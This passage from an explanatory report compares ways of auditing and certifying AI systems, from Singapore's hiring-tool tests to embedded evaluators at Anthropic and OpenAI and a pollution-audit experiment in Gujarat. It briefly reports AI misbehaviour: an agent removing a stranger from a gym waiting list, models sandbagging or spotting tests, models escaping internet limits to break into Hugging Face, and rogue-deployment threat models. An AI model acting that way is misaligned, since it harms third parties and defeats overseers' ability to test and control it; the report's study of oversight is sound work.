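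The result is a report with no overall pass mark. The foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is an example written for an invented company with a credit-risk model. The company answers "yes" to 32 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The summary lists all three technical tests as successfully run, which means only that the software finished them. In one of them, the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 26% when the test data is slightly disturbed. On fairness, the report gives the gap between two groups and recommends no further action if the company considers the gap acceptable. The report discloses more than a certificate, because B could see all 29 "no" answers, but B has to interpret it.

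### Singapore's outside testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches companies that use generative AI with specialist firms for independent testing. It grew out of a pilot in early 2025 and opened in July of that year (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*). The two companies agree terms, finish the tests within three months and publish a case study. By its 2026 summit, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*.

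One of the applications, Savos from impress.ai, is close to A's tool. It scores CVs against job descriptions, interviews candidates by chat with no human present, and lets recruiters write their own prompts for judging them. IMDA has published an account of how the firm Asenion tested it. Asenion drew on a library of 50,000 invented CVs and calculated impact ratios by race, gender and the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50% of men and 40% of women score above the cut-off, the ratio for women is 0.8.

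For the chat interviewer, Asenion tried to provoke bad behaviour and stopped at the first success, which was enough to rate the risk as high. If nothing worked, it continued until it could say with 95% confidence that the interviewer's failure rate was no more than 1%. About 300 attempts in a row without a success would support that claim, provided they resemble what real candidates would try.

The two teams met weekly for four months and spent roughly 220 hours on the project, partly because the software had not been designed for outside testing. Employers can learn from the published account how Asenion tested Savos, but not how well Savos performed, because the account gives no impact ratios and no count of successful attacks.

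On 14 October 2026 Singapore named the first five firms in a new accreditation programme for AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The foundation warns in *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* that it does not certify any AI system as safe and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk.

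The foundation and IMDA also released a testing guide for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It tells testers to examine everything the agent did as well as the result. Chee describes an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place would probably have passed the agent.

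### How each scheme would handle a hidden bias

Suppose A's tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and so ranks women who have taken maternity leave lower. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether A tests for bias and acts on the results. If A does both conscientiously, but tests only on CVs without career breaks, the auditor will find the procedure in order even though the tool is still biased.

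Under CertifAIEd, A would have to argue that this particular tool meets the criteria on bias. An assessor who knows about recruitment might then ask about career breaks, but one who doesn't would see the same clean results as A.

The biases that outside testing can find depend on how the testers construct the CVs. In a 2025 test of a candidate-scoring tool from the company Mind Interview, the testers kept the interview answers fixed and changed only the sex and race of the invented candidates (AI Verify Foundation, *Fairly AI x Mind*). This isolates the effect of sex itself well, but because nothing else changes, it would miss a bias that works through employment gaps. Asenion modelled its CVs on real populations, which could expose such a bias if the modelling included realistic careers. Records of real applicants would be better evidence, but impress.ai had few to offer.

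A tool can pass even when testers detect bias. The threshold in the Mind Interview test was an impact ratio of 80%, so the tool would still pass if identical answers succeeded 50% of the time when they came from men and 40% when they came from women.

### What the scope should name, and when to look again

A certificate that named only "A's AI hiring platform" would be nearly useless to B. A better one might cover version 4.2 of the ranking tool, used to shortlist applicants for office jobs in Britain, with a recruiter reviewing every rejection. It might also state that C did not examine video interviews or the security of customers' own systems. The two Singapore tests show why each of these details matters.

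- **Version.** Savos ran on language models from an outside supplier, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If the supplier's model changes, scores may change even though impress.ai has not touched its own code.
- **Use.** Savos lets recruiters write their own prompts for assessing candidates, so each customer can create something that no tester has seen.
- **Population.** Asenion made a second set of CVs to match Singapore's population, because a ratio from a North American sample would not show who was losing out in Singapore, or by how much.
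- **Exclusions.** The testers of Mind Interview's tool left security out because only hiring managers used it. If an employer opened the tool to candidates, that reason would disappear, and only a reader who knew about the exclusion would realise it.

C should review the tool again if any of these change, if there is a serious complaint or a new legal requirement, or if the tool gains new powers, such as sending rejections without a recruiter's approval. The AI Verify Foundation treats an assessment as a description of the system at the time of testing, which doesn't cover any later changes.

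Taken literally, that would make most software certificates obsolete within weeks. C can't repeat a four-month exercise every time A corrects a spelling mistake, and A would stop making improvements if it did. It would be more workable for A to rerun an agreed set of tests after every change, and for C to return if the results move by more than an agreed margin. Impress.ai and Asenion say they have turned their tests into a repeatable process, which is most of what this arrangement would require. But C would need to keep some of the tests secret, or A could gradually tune the tool to pass them.

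### Examining the process and the product together

An audit of procedures can miss a bad product, and a product test goes out of date, so it would make sense to do both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, developed at Carnegie Mellon University and partly funded by the accounting firm PwC.

The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system at each stage, from the executives who wanted it to the people it affects, and interviews them about their part in it. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then works through a grid of good practice that covers every stage from the original idea to monitoring after release, grading both the process and the outcome for each item on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For A's tool, one grade might concern how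 carefully A planned its bias tests and another what the tests found, so that careful planning could not mask a biased product.

The system as a whole then receives one of four ratings. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge it. The other three range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting best practice. Certification schemes could adopt the lowest rating so that a company's refusal to share evidence becomes public.

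The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned the tool. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed eleven people across the two cases, and separately gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

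The interviews revealed problems that a test of the finished model would have missed. Staff said the company had built the tagging tool largely to show that it was doing something with AI, and had not properly consulted its intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an intended user wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way of finding out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people could remember, which led Kim and colleagues to recommend starting assessments as early as the planning stage.

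The experts mostly found the method clear and thorough, though one thought it too general and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. A third, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

This is weak evidence that the method works. Its designers applied it themselves, did not compare it with anything else, and did not follow up with either organisation to see whether anything improved. They interviewed nobody who needed housing. More seriously, they collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the half of the method that deals with process but barely tested the half that deals with outcomes. By their own scale, they should probably have given both systems the lowest rating, for inadequate access.

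## What an outside assessor can find out

An assessor can judge only what the developer lets them see. Kim and colleagues had to try out their method without data or performance results from either system. Assessors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

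### Queries, model internals and company records

Most outside tests use queries, meaning that the assessor sends inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. If company A's tool ranks women lower on applications invented by certifier C, C can report that result for that version and those applications. Anyone with the same version can repeat the test. If the test finds no bias, C still can't conclude that the tool is free of it, because C may not have sent the applications that would reveal it.

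A frontier model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the EU code directs developers to minimise this risk in their evaluations. An assessor who can only query the model could report that it gave no useful help with a weapon in the tests, but not that it is unable to help.

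Access to a model's internals can mean access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the activity inside it as it produces an answer, its unedited written reasoning, or copies saved earlier in training. If the reasoning includes a remark that the task looks like a test, the assessor can support the claim that the model recognised this test, and give less weight to its good behaviour. But the assessor can't tell whether the company would notice the same model misbehaving on the company's own network, because that depends on monitoring software and the people who read the alerts.

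To check claims about a company's conduct, an assessor needs access to documents, logs and staff. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An assessor could use such material to establish that the company's monitors covered every training run in a sample from July, but not that the model is safe or that nothing happened outside the records. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, concedes that documents describe the intended design rather than how it works in operation. Interviews can reveal where the two differ, for example if an engineer mentions that the monitor was off for two weeks.

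These kinds of access work best together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Queries can reveal a good deal about means, but motive is harder to judge without seeing the agents' reasoning, and opportunity depends on safeguards inside the company.

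Timing also limits what an assessor can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this with an incident in which OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from wider access, but it seems clearly right on this point.

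### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor took on trust.

- **AAL-1** was the best that existing practice achieved in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal makes this the baseline for all frontier AI.
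- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

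Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A company determined to deceive its auditor might therefore succeed at either of the two levels that are feasible now, and an honest auditor would say so in the report.

Findings about software go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about a company's safety culture might last a year, while one about a model's behaviour might lapse with the next update.

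Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proposal, like much of the literature, conflates two kinds of work. One is producing facts, for example by testing a company's security by attacking it. The other is analysing evidence, mostly produced by others, to judge how large the overall risk is. He doubts that the same organisation should do both, because the skills are so different. This is a fair criticism of any single grade for a whole audit, since a team could test a model very well and then reason badly about what the results mean for the company.

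### Grading independence

Assurance levels mostly concern how deeply the auditor looks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, concentrate on whether the audit is independent of what it examines. They have in mind audits of AI agents, in which the auditor may be an AI agent too, and they grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- **Who assesses.** Self-review gets 0, and a second team under the same management gets 1. A separate organisation that the developer pays gets 2. The top grade goes to an assessor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has an enforceable right of access.
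- **On what system.** An AI auditor that runs on the same model as the agent it checks gets 0, because it probably has the same blind spots. A person who redoes the check by hand gets 3.
- **With whose evidence.** The agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the agent cannot alter, but its provider can, get 1. Records get 2 if any later tampering would show, and 3 if nobody could have faked them in the first place.

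The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose A pays C, C's staff do the checking by hand, and they work from logs that A controls. The grades are 2, 3 and 1, so the audit gets 1. If a public fund paid C and the law gave C a right of access, the first grade would rise to 3, but the audit would still get 1.

The arithmetic behind the second grade is worth following, because AI companies increasingly use AI to check AI. Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is

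*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and the two are unrelated, a fault escapes both 4% of the time. That rises to 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1, where the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. A panel of *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors count for fewer than two, and no panel can count for more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

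Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that an authentic record may be incomplete. In one collection of web pages, 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit, which suggests that it had cut them off. A digital signature on such a record would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page. They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. They would not count a record of unknown scope as coverage.

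The scheme is still a proposal. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but that figure depends on values they chose for the model rather than on measurements of real audits. They also acknowledge that a high grade does not show whether the auditor asked the right questions.

### What a clean test proves

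Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 trials of a system and sees no failures. If the system fails at a true rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper bound, the assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. It could fail up to about 3,000 times in a million uses and still be consistent with that result. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, which is why Asenion needed about 300 failed attacks to support a bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

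Even the 0.3% figure holds only if the trials are independent of one another and represent real use, and AI tests often meet neither condition.

Test prompts are usually not statistically independent, because writing test cases is tedious. A tester may invent 50 scenarios and reword each one 20 times to get 1,000 prompts. If the model treats all the rewordings of a scenario alike, the tester has effectively run only 50 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, or 58,000 failures in a million uses. The effective number of trials is probably between 50 and 1,000, since models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes of wording, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. With a correlation of 0.5 among the rewordings, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 95 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 3%.

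Making the tests representative is harder. Customers do things that testers did not imagine, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it. Attackers search for weak spots instead of sampling at random, and they can reuse any prompt that works, so an average failure rate is almost useless for predicting how often they will succeed. More trials of the same kind would make the published bound look better without solving any of these problems.

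The scoring can also be wrong. If the grading software detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.6%, even if the test has no other flaws.

### Why "insufficient evidence" must be a permitted finding

An assessor who may only pass or fail a system has to reach a verdict even when evidence is missing. Passing the system would treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among common errors of reasoning, but failing it could be unfair to a company that is doing well and has good reasons for secrecy.

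Buck describes a dilemma for anyone who scores AI developers. Making a best guess about withheld information rewards companies for hiding anything damaging, but if the assessor marks them down for secrecy, they can reply that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because it had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

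An assessor who reports "insufficient evidence" avoids both problems by making no claim about Google's security while telling readers that nobody outside could check it. This works only if buyers and regulators don't treat the finding as a pass. Otherwise a company could refuse access without consequence.

Assessors of the most serious risks may need this finding often. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

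Assessors also need to be able to report partly favourable findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail verdict would have either left out that warning or exaggerated it.

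### Assessors inside the company

Since September 2026 the two leading American developers have promised a deeper kind of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

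METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

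Charnock and colleagues argue that being on site lets evaluators handle sensitive systems under physical security and follow up surprises as they arise. Evaluators who already know the company can also respond faster after an incident. Most of the drawbacks fall on the developer, which exposes trade secrets, gives up staff time and risks an outsider discovering something embarrassing or unlawful. Vetting the evaluators, limiting what they take off site and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor would reduce the danger to trade secrets.

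Their recommendations are a useful standard for judging the agreements that followed. Evaluators should see what the developer's own risk assessors see, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators should work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer should have only a narrow right to redact these reports, and the evaluators should say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns should go to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

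### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. In the announcement, Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

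Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

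Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shows evaluators some information that it doesn't publish. It wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but publishing some of the relevant information would help malicious users or competitors. The evaluators publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first major report under these terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard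 to describe without revealing what they concealed.

METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the embedded team saw far more sensitive material. Deeper access will probably bring heavier redaction, so a report without redactions is not necessarily more informative than one with them.

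Buck calls publishing conclusions that rest on unpublished facts "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. It may be the only way to inform the public about matters that have to stay secret, but it requires readers to trust METR's judgement. In this case, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but outside experts won't be able to see it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes).

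The report nonetheless raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

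- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
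- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail.
- **Goodfire** will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer, and will publish some of what it learns.

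In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Work of this kind may well improve OpenAI's models, but it would be generous to call it independent oversight.

The published terms for three of the arrangements differ considerably:

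| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
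| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what staff say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May disclose effect of restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company had already included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, though it also gives the company time to prepare its response. At Anthropic, METR published its report on AI research only three weeks after the company announced METR's access, so any delay was brief.

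### Whether this is employee-like access

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which staff with something awkward to report are unlikely to want.

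OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

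Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should give outsiders some idea of what "scoped" access means. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, Transluce would miss the top grade for who does the assessing because it has no enforceable right of access. If it relies on logs that OpenAI could alter, its overall grade would be 1.

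Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that the company presented it as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. By the standards of Charnock and colleagues, assessments of six weeks or four months are at best an interim step towards continuous assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

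The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, and Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise in internal use, long before release. If Transluce found such a danger in an internal-only model, it could report the danger in full to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would have to wait for OpenAI to disclose it.

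## Who pays the certifier and who chooses it

An AI company normally picks its own certifier, agrees the fee and receives the report, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Even an honest certifier might give the company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline bias test, or leave out an expensive test that the company never asked for.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, pointed to the same arrangement in financial accounting, food safety and carbon offsets. They wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

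### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known failure of this arrangement involved credit rating agencies. In the years before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that could not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the grades, though many of the graded securities were backed by risky loans. When the housing market collapsed, so did the securities and their ratings. The US government had designated the agencies, which gave their grades authority but did not make them more accurate.

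Later research suggests that payment by the rated companies did affect their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have the most business at stake. The market was also very concentrated, but this did not help enough, even though in theory a large agency should be more careful because it has a valuable reputation to lose.

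### How shopping around defeats honest certifiers

Letting companies choose their certifier can do harm even if no certifier is lenient. Suppose 1,000 companies each apply to have one system certified, and 200 of the systems are unfit. A certifier passes 95% of fit systems and, because tests are imperfect, 30% of unfit ones. It therefore certifies 760 fit systems and 60 unfit ones, so about 7% of certified systems are unfit.

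Now suppose each applicant can try up to three certifiers, all equally honest and accurate, and keep the best result. An unfit system fails all three with probability 0.7³, or 34%, so 66% of unfit systems get a certificate. The number of unfit systems with certificates rises from 60 to 131, and their share of all certificates roughly doubles, to 14%.

| Rule | Fit systems certified (of 800) | Unfit systems certified (of 200) | Unfit share of certificates |
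|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 760 | 60 | 7% |
| Best of three | 800 | 131 | 14% |
| At least two passes out of three | 794 | 43 | 5% |

The last row uses the same three assessments as the row above it. If buyers could see every result and insisted on two passes, certificates would be more reliable than they are with a single assessment. Most of the harm therefore comes from hiding the failures. A public register would prevent that fairly cheaply if certifiers had to enter each application when they opened it and its outcome when they closed it.

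The figures are only illustrative and assume that the certifiers make mistakes independently. If all three use the same tests and miss the same faults, a second or third attempt does little to help an unfit applicant. But if one certifier is known to be lenient, passing 60% of unfit systems, and every applicant goes straight to it, the unfit share is again about 14%, after a single attempt each. A register of refusals would not reveal this, because there would be few refusals.

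### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions.

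The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. Yet both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

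Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to try something different in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
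3. Engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where it would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at some of these plants so that the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

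Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the legal limit. For dust and soot in boiler smoke, they reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. They put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that band. If plants had been aiming for the limit, the re-checks would have shown a similar cluster, so the auditors most likely made up passing numbers.

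The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Auditors under the new rules were still not entirely honest, since 39% of their dust and soot readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

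The plants under the new rules then polluted somewhat less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

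This pattern fits the way the regulator used its powers, which gave plants far above the limit the most to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did so in most cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They also estimate benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

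Because the four changes were introduced together, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from taking away the plant's choice of auditor, paying centrally or re-checking the audits. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so there was no separate comparison group for the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the gains might fade over time, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

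### How far the result carries over to AI

AI auditors who depend on a client's goodwill face the same incentive, and it isn't obvious that an auditor in San Francisco would resist it better than one in Surat. The effect probably won't be the same size in AI, though.

Re-checking works only if two people can measure the same thing and get the same answer. This may be easier for A's ranking tool than for a chimney, whose output changes from day to day. If A keeps a copy of the version that C tested, a second team can send it the same applications and should get nearly the same rankings. But much of what assessors of frontier models report is judgement, such as whether the overall risk of a catastrophe is low. Two competent teams could disagree about that even if both were honest.

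Gujarat's auditors invented numbers, which a repeat measurement can expose. An AI assessor who wanted to please a client would more likely agree to a narrow scope, choose easy tests or write a gentle summary, and someone repeating the same tests would find nothing wrong. Anyone re-checking an AI audit would therefore need to be free to run tests that the first assessor left out.

Assigning assessors at random is harder too. The experiment's second year involved 34 audit firms, all trained to take the same kinds of sample. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and each may need weeks to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in complicated fields and suggested assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

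Finally, plants in Gujarat had good reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. If no authority acts when an AI audit finds problems, more honest audits might inform buyers but not make developers change much.

### Why companies should probably pay

If taxpayers paid for the assessment instead of A, they would be subsidising a cost of A's business. Donors may support research into catastrophic risks, but they are unlikely to pay for certifying hundreds of hiring tools. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should bear the cost because they create the risks and profit from the products. They draw on an economic argument that those who engage in a risky activity know most about its dangers but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

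Speed also matters because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. A developer with a budget and a familiar assessor can start an assessment within days, while a public tender might take longer than the model stays on the market.

Expertise costs money too. METR's Elizabeth Barnes writes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore has to compete with those developers for expert staff, whom companies can afford more easily than most charities or agencies can. An assessor who comes back every year also doesn't have to relearn the system.

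These are mostly reasons for A to pay, and only speed and familiarity are reasons for A to choose its assessor. A standing list of assessors, each assigned to a company for several years, would preserve much of both. In Gujarat, competition for clients pushed prices below the cost of doing the work, though keeping prices down is supposed to be another benefit of choice.

### Rules on fees and side business

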